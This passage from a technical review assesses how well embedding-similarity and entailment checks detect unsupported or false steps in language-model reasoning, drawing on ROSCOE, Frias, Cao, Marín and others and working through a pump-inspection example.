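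You and colleagues' ClaimTrees, described earlier, removes a rule from the source and leaves the step unchanged. In the pump example, deleting P2 makes "Pump A failed inspection" unsupported. The same sentence can then serve as both a supported and an unsupported example, so its style and length don't reveal its label. Someone still has to check that no other sentence in the source supports it. The test may also be too easy for a similarity check, since the deleted sentence is often the step's closest match. With the illustrative scores used earlier, deleting P2 lowers the nearest-premise score from 1.00 to 0.70.

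### Annotating what models write

For natural errors, Golovneva and colleagues turned to five datasets:

- GSM8K, which contains school-level maths problems
- DROP, whose questions require counting, sorting or arithmetic with facts from a passage
- e-SNLI, which asks whether one sentence entails another
- CosmosQA and SemEval, which ask common-sense questions about everyday stories

The researchers used existing model-written solutions for GSM8K and had GPT-3 write the reasoning for the other datasets. Five expert annotators rated each chain's overall quality and coherence from 1 to 5, then answered yes-or-no questions about each type of error in each step. Each example took about two and a half minutes to annotate. The researchers had also tried anonymous crowd workers, but found it hard to get accurate labels even when they paid more than $30 an hour on average.

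The questions divide unsupported steps among several labels. Hallucination has the narrow meaning given earlier, so a claim missing from the context may get no error label if it is true and relevant. Factuality covers steps that contradict the context while discussing the same things, such as "Pump A did not fail inspection". The logic question covers, among other things, conclusions without enough support, so it could apply to "Pump B failed inspection".

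### Somers' D

Golovneva and colleagues report their results as Somers' *D*, which measures how well a score orders pairs of chains. Take every possible pair of one damaged and one clean chain. If *R* is the number of pairs in which the damaged chain scores lower, as it should, and *W* is the number in which it scores higher, then

$$D = \frac{R - W}{n_{\text{damaged}} \times n_{\text{clean}}}$$

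Suppose two damaged chains score 0.70 and 0.90 and three clean ones score 0.80, 0.92 and 0.95. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so *D* = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Perfect ordering gives 1, chance gives 0 and completely reversed ordering gives −1. With a yes-or-no label, *D* is the AUROC on another scale:

$$D = 2 \times \text{AUROC} - 1$$

The AUROCs given for ROSCOE in this section are conversions from *D*.

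A more common measure, Kendall's tau, divides *R* − *W* by the number of all pairs, including pairs of two clean or two damaged chains. These pairs have no right order, so they lower tau's maximum. If only four of 210 chains contain an error, a check that separates them perfectly from the rest has a tau of about 0.04 and a *D* of 1.

### What ROSCOE's best results measured

ROSCOE's summary tables give its "semantic alignment" scores a *D* of 0.919 on EntailmentBank and 0.763 on ProofWriter. On the human-judged chains, the figures are 0.578 for DROP and 0.392 for GSM8K. Most of these figures don't measure how well the scores detect steps that the source doesn't support.

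Each figure is the best result from a large group. The group for EntailmentBank contains four scores and eight kinds of damage, so 0.919 is the highest of 32 correlations. The summary tables also omit correlations that were not statistically significant. The appendices show where the four figures came from:

| Dataset | Best *D* | Score | What it detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 0.919 | Repetition-Token | A repeated step |
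| ProofWriter | 0.763 | Faithfulness-Step | A step from another problem |
| DROP | 0.578 | Repetition-Token | Redundant information |
| GSM8K | 0.392 | Repetition-Token | Redundant information |

Repetition-Token compares the steps with each other and ignores the source. Only the ProofWriter figure concerns support.

Golovneva and colleagues attribute ProofWriter's lower correlations to its format. The source is a list of facts and rules that a valid proof can combine in various orders, so the steps are hard to judge in sequence. The appendices point to another reason. Sound proofs in ProofWriter can repeat a step exactly or with only a word or two changed. In the printed example, an undamaged proof twice uses the rule that round things eat the cow. Repetition-Token therefore reached only 0.606 on ProofWriter, and the best result came from a different score and a different kind of damage.

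### Results for unsupported steps

Faithfulness-Step, the average nearest-premise score on ROSCOE's scale, is a more relevant measure. The table gives its *D* for the three kinds of damage that create unsupported steps. The first number in each cell comes from the original SimCSE encoder, and the second from the same encoder after Golovneva and colleagues trained it on damaged solutions.

| Dataset | Inserted step | Negated step | Replaced name |
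|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 0.777 → 0.392 | 0.358 → 0.538 | 0.110 → −0.115 |
| ProofWriter | 0.732 → 0.763 | 0.481 → 0.726 | 0.494 → 0.536 |
| EQASC | 0.630 → 0.630 | 0.308 → 0.907 | −0.204 → −0.118 |
| MATH | 0.229 → 0.223 | 0.142 → 0.614 | Not tested |
| AQUA | 0.179 → 0.165 | 0.224 → 0.826 | Not tested |

ASDIV is missing because its solutions have only one step and the researchers damaged only their numbers and operations.

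Inserted steps were about as easy to detect in ProofWriter as in EntailmentBank with the original encoder, and much easier after the extra training.

Inserted steps were much harder to detect in MATH and AQUA, where the original encoder's AUROCs were 0.61 and 0.59. Correct steps in these datasets often contain new equations or intermediate results, so they may resemble the problem little more than an unrelated step does. Replaced names were hard to detect even in ordinary language. In EQASC, chains with a replaced name tended to score slightly higher than the originals.

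Training greatly improved the detection of negated steps, but the same rules produced the damage in training and testing, so the encoder may have learned to recognise the patterns those rules create. Human factuality labels provide a partial test, since a negated step would usually count as a factuality error. On DROP, *D* for these errors rose only from 0.477 to 0.496 after training, and on e-SNLI it fell from 0.257 to 0.096. The other three datasets showed gains of less than 0.08. The large improvement on synthetic negations therefore didn't carry over to the errors that models made.

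The human-judged results for hallucinations alone are even less encouraging. These figures use the trained encoder:

| Dataset | Chains | With a hallucination | *D* | With a factuality error | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 210 | 4 | 0.143 | 19 | 0.496 |
| GSM8K | 200 | 8 | −0.138 | 56 | 0.014 |
| e-SNLI | 151 | 4 | −0.146 | 15 | 0.096 |
| CosmosQA | 195 | 9 | 0.256 | 44 | 0.149 |
| SemEval | 209 | 2 | 0.694 | 31 | 0.189 |

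None of the hallucination results is statistically significant, including the 0.694 for SemEval, which is based on two chains. With four bad chains among 210, the *D* of a useless score would have a standard error of about 0.29. These results can't establish whether Faithfulness-Step works on natural hallucinations.

A few other ROSCOE scores reached significance for hallucinations, but with more than 100 such tests across the five datasets, five or six would be expected to do so by chance.

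"Hallucination" also means different things in the two experiments. In the damaged chains, it means a random step from another problem. For the human annotators, Golovneva and colleagues illustrate it with a problem about a basketball team in which two players order vegetarian meals. The model writes that these meals contain two ounces of meat in total. This sentence has the right players and meals, so it resembles the source far more than a random step would. As with the swapped and natural hallucinations in the threshold tests, a good result on one kind is little evidence of a good result on the other.

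Most of ROSCOE's scores that use a reference solution had nearly perfect results on inserted steps, but this was because the test's undamaged chains were exact copies of the reference, so an added step almost always lowered the scores. The two exceptions, Commonsense and Missing Step, did no better than chance because they measure whether reference steps are missing from the chain, and an insertion removes none. On GSM8K's human-judged chains, the Hallucination score had a *D* of 0.371 to 0.629, depending on the encoder, compared with 0.532 for ROUGE-1, which counts shared words.

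### A test for premise citations

A test of premise citations needs more specific labels than ROSCOE or FG-PRM provides. Mukherjee and colleagues' PERL comes closer in one respect, because it labels both the premises and the errors in each solution. But those premises are the ones a step needs, which may differ from the ones a model cites. An annotator could record the difference by answering three questions about each step:

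| Step | Does the cited premise exist? | Does it support the step? | Does the whole source support the step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump A failed inspection [P2] | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pump A failed inspection [P4] | No | – | Yes |
| Pump A is shut down [P1] | Yes | Only in part | Yes |
| Pump B failed inspection [P3] | Yes | No | No |
| Pump A did not fail inspection [P2] | Yes | No, contradicts it | No, contradicts it |
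| The operator reported a leak [P4] | No | – | No |

These answers distinguish nonexistent, misattributed and contradicted citations from one another. They also distinguish bad citations from unsupported claims, which need a different check. At least two people should label a sample independently so that their agreement can be measured.

The test should score individual steps. ROSCOE's annotators labelled steps, but its correlations compare whole chains, so they would not reveal a case where a chain scored low because of a harmless step while the bad step scored high.

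All steps based on one source document should go into the same split, either calibration or testing. If half the steps about a contract are used to set the threshold and the other half to test it, the result is weak evidence of how the check will perform on a new contract. A damaged solution and its clean original should also go into the same split. Confidence intervals should be computed with the document as the unit.

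Two simple baselines would show what the embeddings add. The first is word overlap, computed like the nearest-premise score by finding, for each step, the source sentence that contains the largest share of its words. On inserted steps in EntailmentBank, ROUGE-1 had a *D* of 0.410, compared with 0.777 for Faithfulness-Step using the original encoder. This suggests that embeddings have an advantage, although ROUGE-1 compared whole texts rather than single steps. The second baseline should use only the step, for example its length or perplexity. If it does well, as Perplexity-Step did on EQASC, the test data contain clues unrelated to the source.

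Natural errors should make up at least part of the test set, but collecting them takes time. In ROSCOE's human-judged data, 27 of 965 chains (2.8%) contained a hallucination. At that rate, finding about 130 such chains, enough to estimate *D* to within roughly 0.1, would mean labelling more than 4,600 chains, which would take nearly 200 hours at two and a half minutes each. Researchers could save time by choosing models and tasks with more errors, or by labelling extra steps that a check flags. If they label flagged steps, they also need a random sample to find errors that the check misses.

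The main result should be the false positive rate at a fixed recall, given separately for each type of error. As in the threshold tests, a check with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. The *D* of 0.777 on EntailmentBank corresponds to an AUROC of 0.89. If the scores of damaged and clean chains followed normal distributions with the same spread, a check that caught 95% of the damaged chains would also flag about 47% of the clean ones.

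## False claims that stay close to the source

Step (e), "Pump A did not fail inspection", contradicts P2 but keeps its subject and most of its words, so a nearest-premise score would probably rank it among the best-supported steps in the trace, above some sound deductions. Tightening the threshold a little won't catch an error like this.

### Why a small edit barely moves the vector

Imagine a very simple encoder that gives every word its own vector, all of equal length and at right angles to each other, and adds up the vectors in a sentence. If two sentences of *n* different words differ in *k* of them, their cosine is

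$$\cos = \frac{n-k}{n}$$

Replacing one word in ten gives a cosine of 0.90, even if the new word reverses the meaning. Inserting "not" into a ten-word sentence gives 0.95. Swapping the names in "Alice called Bob" gives 1.00, because the sum ignores word order. A faithful paraphrase that keeps only three of the original ten words gets 0.30.

Real encoders do much better than this because they use context and learn to place paraphrases close together. But "failed inspection" and "passed inspection" occur in the same kinds of report, and ordinary contrastive training does little to teach an encoder to separate phrases with similar wording but different meanings.

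The problem is worse because people can usually reverse a statement by changing a word or two, while restating it faithfully replaces most of the words, as Frias (2026) points out in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*. Frias measures this with the Jaccard index, the number of words two texts share divided by the number that occur in either. In the test sentences, natural reversals had an average index of about 0.72 with the original, and faithful rewrites had about 0.06.

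To separate meaning from wording, Frias wrote four variants of each of 20 sentences with a language model's help. Two variants kept the meaning, one with most of the same words and one with different words. The other two reversed the meaning, again with one keeping most of the words and one changing them. Nine encoder configurations scored all 80 pairs on two tasks.

When close reversals were compared with reworded agreements, as in natural text, the AUROC was 0 in 13 of 18 comparisons and never exceeded 0.04. In those 13, every reversal scored as more similar to the original than every reworded agreement. With word overlap held equal, the AUROC ranged from 0.44 to 0.815. The two strongest encoders, bge and mxbai, reached 0.79 to 0.90 in separating close reversals from close paraphrases.

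So the vectors of the better encoders contain information about reversals, but differences in wording usually outweigh it. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only ten pairs of each kind per task and one annotator. The 95% confidence interval for the best result, 0.90, runs from 0.73 to 1.00.

A premise check has to handle a mix of steps, since some supported ones paraphrase their source loosely and some false ones nearly copy it. Frias found that the best threshold differed by 0.11 to 0.56 between close and distant wordings, so no single threshold suits both. Giving a classifier word overlap as well as cosine similarity seemed to help at first, with a balanced accuracy of 0.750 (chance is 0.5), but accuracy fell to 0.533 on separately written texts.

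### Negation and opposites

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with its negation and with a paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", which people had rated as nearly equivalent. Eight of nine encoders gave the negation a higher cosine similarity than the paraphrase, and the ninth gave both 0.95. For bge-base-en-v1.5, the paraphrase scored 0.88 and the negation 0.96.

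Cao then repeated the comparison on many pairs from the STS Benchmark, using eight general-purpose encoders. When people had rated the similarity of two sentences at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, the encoders placed the paraphrase closer than the negation 77% of the time. For pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, which roughly agree but differ in some details, the negation was closer about half the time. A supported step that leaves out part of its premise could easily fall into this range.

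Opposites make the task harder because two changes can cancel each other out. "Pump A did not pass inspection" agrees with P2, although it adds "not" and replaces "failed" with "pass". The SemAntoNeg benchmark tests whether an encoder can pick which of three such sentences keeps the original meaning, and random guessing scores 33%. The older encoder all-mpnet-base-v2 scored 31%, and the eight general-purpose encoders averaged 59%.

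A larger encoder sometimes helps. The 7-billion-parameter gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct scored 82% on SemAntoNeg, while SFR-Embedding-2_R, built on a language model of about the same size, scored 59%.

Cao improved these scores without retraining the encoders. The method takes sentences with a true paraphrase and a negation, and works out how much each dimension *k* of the vectors helps place the paraphrase closer. After averaging and rescaling these contributions to get *v̄ₖ*, it assigns the dimension a weight of

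$$w_k = \frac{e^{a\bar{v}_k}}{\sum_i e^{a\bar{v}_i}}$$

With *a* = 0, all dimensions count equally, and a larger *a* gives more weight to dimensions that respond to negation. The program multiplies the stored vectors by these weights before computing the cosine, so this adds very little computation.

On the STS pairs, this raised the general-purpose encoders' average accuracy from 77% to 82%, while their correlation with human similarity ratings fell by about one percentage point. On SemAntoNeg, weights learned from 200 examples raised their average accuracy from 59% to 74%. The best encoder on each test still got more than 10% of comparisons wrong.

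In *Sentence Smith* (2025), Li, Michail and colleagues tested 29 encoders on five kinds of edit. Their program parses a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, changes the graph and turns it back into text. It keeps the result only if an entailment model classifies it as a contradiction with more than 90% confidence. Two annotators checked 200 of the remaining pairs and agreed that the meaning had changed in at least 98% of them.

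The table shows how often an encoder placed the altered sentence at least as close to the original as it placed a true paraphrase. Each example is an altered version of "The inspector tested the old pump."

| Edit | Example | Encoder misled |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite word | The inspector tested the new pump | 31.0% |
| Negation | The inspector did not test the old pump | 29.2% |
| Swapped roles | The old pump tested the inspector | 20.8% |
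| Removed detail | The inspector tested the pump | 10.3% |
| Broader term | The inspector tested the old machine | 8.7% |

The last two examples follow from the original, so a premise check should accept them. Removing part of a sentence, such as "not", can also reverse its meaning, and the entailment filter was meant to keep only reversals like that.

The wording of the paraphrases again made a large difference. Li and colleagues took some from PAWS, where they closely resemble the originals, and others from ChatGPT, which varied the wording more. Sentence-t5-large, the best encoder on average, scored 0.95 with the PAWS paraphrases and 0.80 with the ChatGPT ones, on a measure that combines AUROC with the share of correct comparisons.

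### Changed numbers

In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 encoders on matching financial questions with answers. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", the candidates might be "Investor Alice owns a 20% stake" and "Investor Alice owns a 5% stake". An encoder succeeds if the right answer has the higher cosine similarity with the question.

The average accuracy was 54%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Encoders based on large language models averaged 56% and the others 51%. Accuracy also depended on the format of the numbers. It was 50% for four-digit integers and much higher for single-digit decimals such as 0.8, on which the best encoder, NV-Embed-v2, reached 74%.

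This test is harder than checking whether a step repeats a number correctly, because the encoder has to represent that 20 is more than 15. In a second experiment, which is closer to a premise check, Deng and colleagues put each number from 1 to 1,000 into the same long sentence about a shareholding and measured the cosine between consecutive versions. The scores clustered near 1. They were more spread out when the encoder received only the numbers, so the surrounding words seem to obscure the change in the number.

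A program can avoid this problem by extracting the numbers from the step and its matched premise and comparing them directly. That would catch an altered dose or pressure, but not a correctly copied number that belongs to another experiment.

### Names, roles and quantifiers

"Pump B failed inspection" differs from P2 by a single letter. There is less evidence on swapped names than on negation, but it suggests that they are hard to detect. In ROSCOE's tests, chains with a replaced name sometimes scored higher than the originals. *Invariant Atoms* (2026) studied the internal representations of two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and found that swapping an entity separated sentences less well than changing the claim about it. The same ranking may not hold for encoders, because the representations studied were not sentence embeddings.

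The 29 encoders made errors less often on reversed roles than on negation, so they use word order. The remaining errors may be hard for a person to notice too, since "the supplier sued the operator" and "the operator sued the supplier" contain the same words.

The biggest gap in this evidence is that none of these studies reports separate results for changes involving quantifiers such as "every", "some" and "no". For example, "No pump that fails inspection is shut down" contradicts P1 by changing one word, and "Every pump is shut down" drops P1's condition.

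The closest evidence comes from a working system that Frias examined. The system compares an instruction with a rewritten version and flags the rewrite if their cosine similarity is below 0.60. Frias tested it on 56 rewrites that changed the meaning and 15 that preserved it, and it flagged none of the 71. One rewrite changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug", and the two instructions had a cosine similarity of 0.96.

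The threshold was clearly far too low, since all 71 cosines were above 0.83, but a better one would hardly have helped. The table gives the AUROC for each type of change on two sets of instructions. A value below 0.5 means that the altered instructions tended to score as more similar to the original than the faithful rewrites did.

| Change | First set | Separately written set |
|---|---|---|
| "Must" weakened to "should" | 0.000 | 0.125 |
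| Different quantity or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Deleted condition | 0.480 | 0.467 |

The system used a shortened version of nomic-embed-text-v1.5, which was one of the weaker configurations in the balanced test. Other encoders may do better. Still, weakened obligations and changed quantities were harder for the system than negation, which has received far more attention.

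For a premise check, strengthening a source's claim is often worse than weakening it. If the source says that an operator "should" stop the pump, a step saying that the operator "must" do so claims more than the source supports. The cosine similarity between the two sentences is the same whichever one is the source.

A fair test of any of these edits needs a control, because adding a word may move the vector regardless of the word's meaning. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) proposes one for negation in Dutch and English. It inserts "not" into one copy of a sentence and the same number of meaningless tokens into another. If both copies move equally far from the original, the encoder is responding to the insertion rather than the negation.

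### Marín's three types of hallucination

*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) classifies false answers that models give, rather than edited true sentences like those above, by where their vectors lie. The taxonomy centers on a question's "plausibility region", the set of vectors for answers that fit the topic and share the vocabulary, names and sentence structure of well-grounded answers.

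Suppose that someone supplies P1 to P3 and asks, "Which pump failed inspection?"

| Type | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I: unfaithfulness near the question | The answer is closer to the question than to the source | "The pump that failed is the one that did not pass inspection." |
| II: confabulation | The answer lies outside the plausibility region | "The harbour tribunal sealed the turbine hall." |
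| III: factual error within the frame | The answer lies inside the region but is false | "Pump B failed inspection." |

Marín predicts that geometry can detect the first two types but not factual errors within the frame. For example, "Sydney" and "Canberra" both fit a question about the capital of Australia, and contrastive training provides no signal about which is true.

The categories can overlap, and one answer may contain several types of error. The plausibility region has no measured boundary, so Marín has to infer a dataset's main type of error from how people built or annotated it.

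### The Semantic Grounding Index

To detect answers that stay near the question, Marín uses the Semantic Grounding Index (SGI). Let *q* be the question, *c* the supplied context and *r* the response, and let θ be the angle between two vectors. Then

$$\text{SGI}(r;q,c) = \frac{\theta(r,q)}{\theta(r,c)}, \qquad \theta(a,b) = \arccos\big(\cos(a,b)\big)$$

A response 60° from the question and 40° from the context has an index of 1.5. If the angles are reversed, the index is 0.67. Values below 1 suggest that the response repeats or elaborates on the question without using the source.

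Marín tested the index on 10,000 of HaluEval's question-answering examples. The index averaged 1.18 for correct answers and 0.91 for hallucinated ones. Across five encoders, the AUROC ranged from 0.776 to 0.824, with a mean of 0.805. The encoders also gave similar scores to individual answers, with an average correlation of 0.85. The results table includes two encoders, bge-base and e5-base, that aren't in the paper's list of models, which makes the experiment harder to reproduce exactly.

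The index could be useful when a user supplies a false premise. If someone asks, "Given that pump B leaked, which pumps are shut down?", a step that repeats the claim about the leak will probably be closer to the question than to P1, P2 or P3. Nobody seems to have tested the index on reasoning steps, though, and some steps restate the question for good reason.

The index does not help detect the other pump errors. An invented claim 80° from the question and 75° from the context has an index of 1.07, so it counts as grounded although it is far from both. Step (e) is very close to the source and would probably get a high index. Marín limits the method to responses that stay near the question and recommends other methods for responses that move away from both texts.

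### The Directional Grounding Index

For confabulation, Marín uses the direction in which an answer moves away from its question. The Directional Grounding Index, written Γ, needs a reference set of *N* questions with verified answers. With all vectors scaled to length 1, the method first computes the direction from each question to its answer:

$$\hat{\delta}(q,r) = \frac{\hat{\phi}(r)-\hat{\phi}(q)}{\lVert\hat{\phi}(r)-\hat{\phi}(q)\rVert}$$

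Here φ̂(*r*) and φ̂(*q*) are the scaled vectors of the answer and question. The method averages the directions over the reference set, scales the average to length 1, and compares a new pair with it:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{\delta}(q_i,r_i), \qquad \hat{\mu} = \frac{\mu}{\lVert\mu\rVert}, \qquad \Gamma(q,r) = \hat{\delta}(q,r)\cdot\hat{\mu}$$

In two dimensions, suppose a question lies at (1, 0) and verified answers typically move from there towards (0, 1). A new answer at (0, 1) has Γ = 1, while one at (0, −1) has Γ = 0. Cosine similarity can't distinguish these answers because both have a cosine of 0 with the question. A local version of the index averages only the reference pairs whose questions are most similar to the new question.

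Marín compared Γ with a small entailment model on three sets of human-annotated text. On 900 expert-judged claims from ExpertQA, Γ's AUROC was about 0.70, which was 0.243 higher than the entailment model's 0.452. On 102 sentences from WikiBio, Γ's AUROC was 0.131 lower than the entailment model's, and on FELM the two methods did about equally well.

Marín attributes this pattern to the mix of errors. Experts may be more likely to mark claims that clearly depart from accepted knowledge, while WikiBio counts any wrong detail as an error, including a wrong date in an otherwise normal biography. This is plausible, but nobody independently labelled the errors as confabulations or errors within the frame, so the experiment doesn't test the explanation separately.

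### False answers written by a person

To avoid the telltale phrasing that model-written false answers can have, Marín collected answers from a person who didn't know the subject. The procedure had four steps:

1. choose a question with one accepted answer
2. write a correct answer from reliable sources
3. have a non-expert answer from memory, without looking anything up
4. match the lengths of the two answers to within 20%

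The result was 212 pairs in nine fields, including programming, finance, medicine and law. Marín also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write plausible false answers to the same questions and drew 500 pairs from HaluEval for comparison. Detection succeeds if the correct answer has a higher cosine similarity to the question than the false one does, so guessing would succeed 50% of the time.

| Encoder | Person | Claude | HaluEval |
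|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 69.3% | 72.6% | 95.4% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 78.3% | 75.9% | 97.2% |
| bge-small-en-v1.5 | 71.7% | 73.1% | 96.6% |
| gte-small | 69.3% | 73.6% | 88.4% |

Scores fall from 88–97% on HaluEval to 69–78% on the answers written by a person. Entailment did even worse on those answers, scoring 57.5%. Claude's false answers were about as hard to detect as the person's, so instructing a model to write false answers doesn't by itself make them easy to detect. HaluEval seems to be easy for another reason, perhaps the way its answers differ in length and content.

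Even 69–78% is optimistic for practical use, because the test compares a false answer with the correct answer to the same question. A deployed check has only one answer to score and must compare that score with a fixed threshold. For gte-small, the average gap between the scores of correct and false answers was only 0.011, which ordinary differences between questions could easily hide.

Marín describes three ways in which the person's answers went wrong:

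- **Keeping the register.** An answer about a type of US retirement account invents tax rules and limits, but every term belongs to finance.
- **Filling in a template.** An answer about the SQL command GROUP BY says that it splits a query among several processors, when it actually groups rows. The structure of the explanation is the same as in a correct one.
- **Replacing the mechanism.** An answer about the gene-editing tool CRISPR describes protein folding instead of cutting DNA, which brings in vocabulary from another part of biology.

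The third kind should be the easiest to detect because it changes the vocabulary, and the results broadly support this. The detection rate was 87.8% in fields about how something in the world works, but only 56.9% in fields where answers follow a template.

A contract or maintenance log may resemble the template fields more, since many of its sentences have the same structure and differ only in a name, date or amount. But this is extrapolated from answers to questions, and the dataset is small. One English-speaking non-expert wrote all 212 false answers, and four of the nine fields have fewer than 15 pairs. Another person might invent different kinds of falsehood, and results in other languages are unknown.

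### Factual errors within the right frame

Marín tested the third prediction on TruthfulQA, which pairs each of 817 questions with a true answer and a false one based on a common misconception. Both answers are usually about the same subject.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Cosine between question and answer | 0.365 |
| Directional index, tested on held-out questions | 0.535 |
| Directional index, with test answers in the reference set | 0.579 |
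| Classifier trained on the vectors | 0.731 |
| Entailment model | 0.311 |

The cosine result is below chance, so the false answers tended to be closer to the questions than the true answers were. The directional index did little better than chance once Marín held out the test questions. This fits the prediction, but the trained classifier's score of 0.731 shows that the vectors contain some information that separates true answers from false ones.

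Marín attributes the classifier's success to style, because the true answers are longer and more cautious, while the false ones are short and confident. The same difference might explain why cosine and entailment favoured the false answers. A test using answers matched for length and style would show whether any signal about truth remains, but Marín did not run one on this dataset.

The paper is inconsistent about how far the result extends. It calls the prediction a working hypothesis and acknowledges that no formal proof covers every encoder, but concludes that geometry cannot, in principle, detect such errors. The experiment supports the narrower claim that these particular methods fail when given only a question and an answer.

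A premise check can also compare a step with its source. If the source contains the sentence "Canberra is the capital of Australia", an exact copy has a cosine of 1.00, and replacing "Canberra" with "Sydney" lowers the score. This difference is detectable when supported steps copy the source exactly, but a supported step that paraphrases the source may score lower than the false near copy. Frias's balanced test suggests that strong encoders still provide some useful signal in such cases, but not enough for one threshold to work for both close and loose wordings.

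### Two results on HaluEval

Marín reports an AUROC of 0.941 for plain cosine similarity on HaluEval. *The Semantic Illusion* reports that embeddings wrongly flagged 100% of correct answers on the same benchmark. The figures seem to contradict each other, but they come from different comparisons and use different statistics:

| | Marín | *The Semantic Illusion* |
|---|---|---|
| Texts compared | Question and answer | Source and answer |
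| Main encoder | sentence-t5-large | bge-base-en-v1.5 |
| Statistic | AUROC over all thresholds | False positive rate at about 95% recall |
| Result | 0.941 | 100% |

The choice of statistic accounts for part of the difference. If the scores of correct and false answers followed normal distributions with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.941 would correspond to a false positive rate of about 29% at 95% recall. That rate would still be too high for many uses, but it is far below 100%.

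The two figures could describe the same score if a small share of the false answers looked less suspicious than every correct answer and nearly all the rest looked more suspicious than every correct answer. Such a sharp split is very unlikely.

The choice of texts to compare probably matters more. Suppose the question is "Which pump failed inspection?", the correct answer is "Pump A failed inspection," and the false answer is "Pump B was inspected on 3 March and shut down." The correct answer repeats the question's wording, so it has a higher cosine similarity with the question. Both answers reuse words from the source, so comparing them with the source could give similar scores. *The Semantic Illusion* examined 30 HaluEval hallucinations and classified 87% as subtle rewordings of the source or plausible inferences from it, which fits this explanation.

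However, Marín's other results don't fit it so well. In the pairwise test, correct answers were usually closer to the question than hallucinated ones. They also had a higher average SGI (1.18 against 0.91), which means they were closer still to the source. For example, a correct answer 50° from the question with an SGI of 1.18 would be about 42° from the source, while a false answer 70° from the question with an SGI of 0.91 would be about 77° from the source. If these averages describe typical answers, comparing answers with the source should have worked well on Marín's data.

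Marín also reports that, for two of the encoders, the average cosine between HaluEval's correct and false answers to the same question was only about 0.10 to 0.11. That is surprisingly low for answers on the same topic, and hard to reconcile with the "subtle rewordings" in *The Semantic Illusion*. Differences in how the examples were selected or prepared could explain the discrepancy, as could an error in either analysis.

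Running both comparisons on the same HaluEval examples, with the same encoder and both statistics, would settle the question. Marín's 0.941 measures how closely an answer matches its question, so until someone runs that test, it is not evidence that a premise check works. The 100% figure measures closeness to a source, but for whole answers rather than single steps.

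## Supported steps that are flagged

Step (b), "Pump A is shut down", follows from P1 and P2 together. It combines the shutdown from P1 with pump A from P2, so each premise resembles it only in part. A similarity check may therefore flag the step even though the deduction is sound.

The simple encoder from the previous section, which gives every word its own vector, shows how this happens. If we ignore grammatical words and count "shut down" and "3 March" as one word each, every premise has four words and step (b) has three. Step (b) shares two words with P1 and two with P2, so its cosine with each is 2/√(3 × 4), or 0.58. The unsupported step (c), "Pump B failed inspection", shares three of its four words with each premise and scores 0.75. Any threshold that accepts (b) therefore also accepts (c). Real encoders give different numbers, but step (b) is still compared with one premise at a time,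 and each premise matches only part of it.

Steps like this may be common. *FactCG* (2025) used GPT-4o to turn documents into graphs of linked facts and counted how many links each supported claim in RAGTruth needed. About 57% of the claims in summaries and 49% of those in answers to questions needed two or more. One sentence can contain several links, so the share that needs several sentences is probably lower. The problem may not show up in popular tests, because claims in fact-checking sets such as FEVER rarely require more than one evidence sentence (*WiCE*, 2023).

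### Why the maximum misses joint support

The nearest-premise score looks at each source sentence separately and keeps the best result. With the simple encoder, it gives step (b) the same score for three different sources:

| Source | Supports (b)? | Nearest-premise score |
|---|---|---|
| P1 only | No | 0.58 |
| P2 only | No | 0.58 |
| P1 and P2 | Yes | 0.58 |

The third case's score equals the higher of the first two cases' scores, so no threshold can accept the third case and reject both of the others. A better encoder would change the scores, but this equality would remain.

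Replacing cosine similarity with entailment doesn't solve this if the score is still the maximum over individual premises. *TRUE* (2022) describes SummaC, a method for checking summaries. One version takes the highest entailment probability between a summary sentence and any single document sentence. Even a perfect entailment model would give (b) a low probability with either P1 or P2, because neither entails it alone.

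### Deductive additivity

One possible repair is to add the vectors of two premises and compare the step with the sum. Sprague, Bostrom and colleagues (2023), in *Deductive Additivity for Planning of Natural Language Proofs*, tested this as a fast way to choose which facts to combine when building a proof. They say that an encoder *E* has deductive additivity if, for premises *pₐ* and *p_b* and a valid conclusion *d*,

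$$\cos\big(E(p_a)+E(p_b),\,E(d)\big) > \cos\big(E(p_a)+E(p_b),\,E(x)\big)$$

for every statement *x* that the two premises do not entail. In other words, the sum should lie closer to what follows than to anything that doesn't.

The researchers tested SimCSE, OpenAI's Ada embeddings (which they call GPT3) and a tuned version of Ada with three extra layers. They trained those layers with a contrastive loss that pulled the sum of two premises towards their conclusion and away from other conclusions, including ones from the same proof. The training proofs came from EntailmentBank, which covers school science. They tested the models on EntailmentBank's test set and Everyday Norms: Why Not, which covers reasons for not doing something.

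The table gives the average cosine between a conclusion in EntailmentBank and the sum of two premises:

| Encoder | Two random premises | One correct, one random | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCSE | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Ada | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Ada, tuned | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The correct pairs clearly scored higher than random pairs, but their scores overlapped much more with those of half-correct pairs. There are also far more half-correct pairs than correct ones. If two of 20 premises are correct, one of the 190 possible pairs is correct and 36 are half correct. In a premise check, a half-correct pair corresponds to a step with a missing premise, which the check needs to catch.

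Sprague and colleagues then ranked all the pairs for each conclusion and averaged the reciprocal of the correct pair's rank, so first place counts as 1 and second as 0.5. On EntailmentBank, both versions of Ada averaged 0.54 and SimCSE 0.46. BM25, which relies on shared words, reached 0.47. A model that processed both premises and the conclusion together reached 0.78. A proof-building program completed 61% of the proofs with that model, 49% with Ada and 43% with BM25.

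To see which kinds of reasoning were difficult, the researchers had GPT-3.5 write ten deductions in each of 14 categories, along with altered premises. Ada averaged 0.96 on comparisons such as "John is stronger than Sue", but 0.70 on modus tollens (if A implies B and B is false, A is false) and 0.62 on composition. Tuning lowered Ada's score in nine categories and raised it in three.

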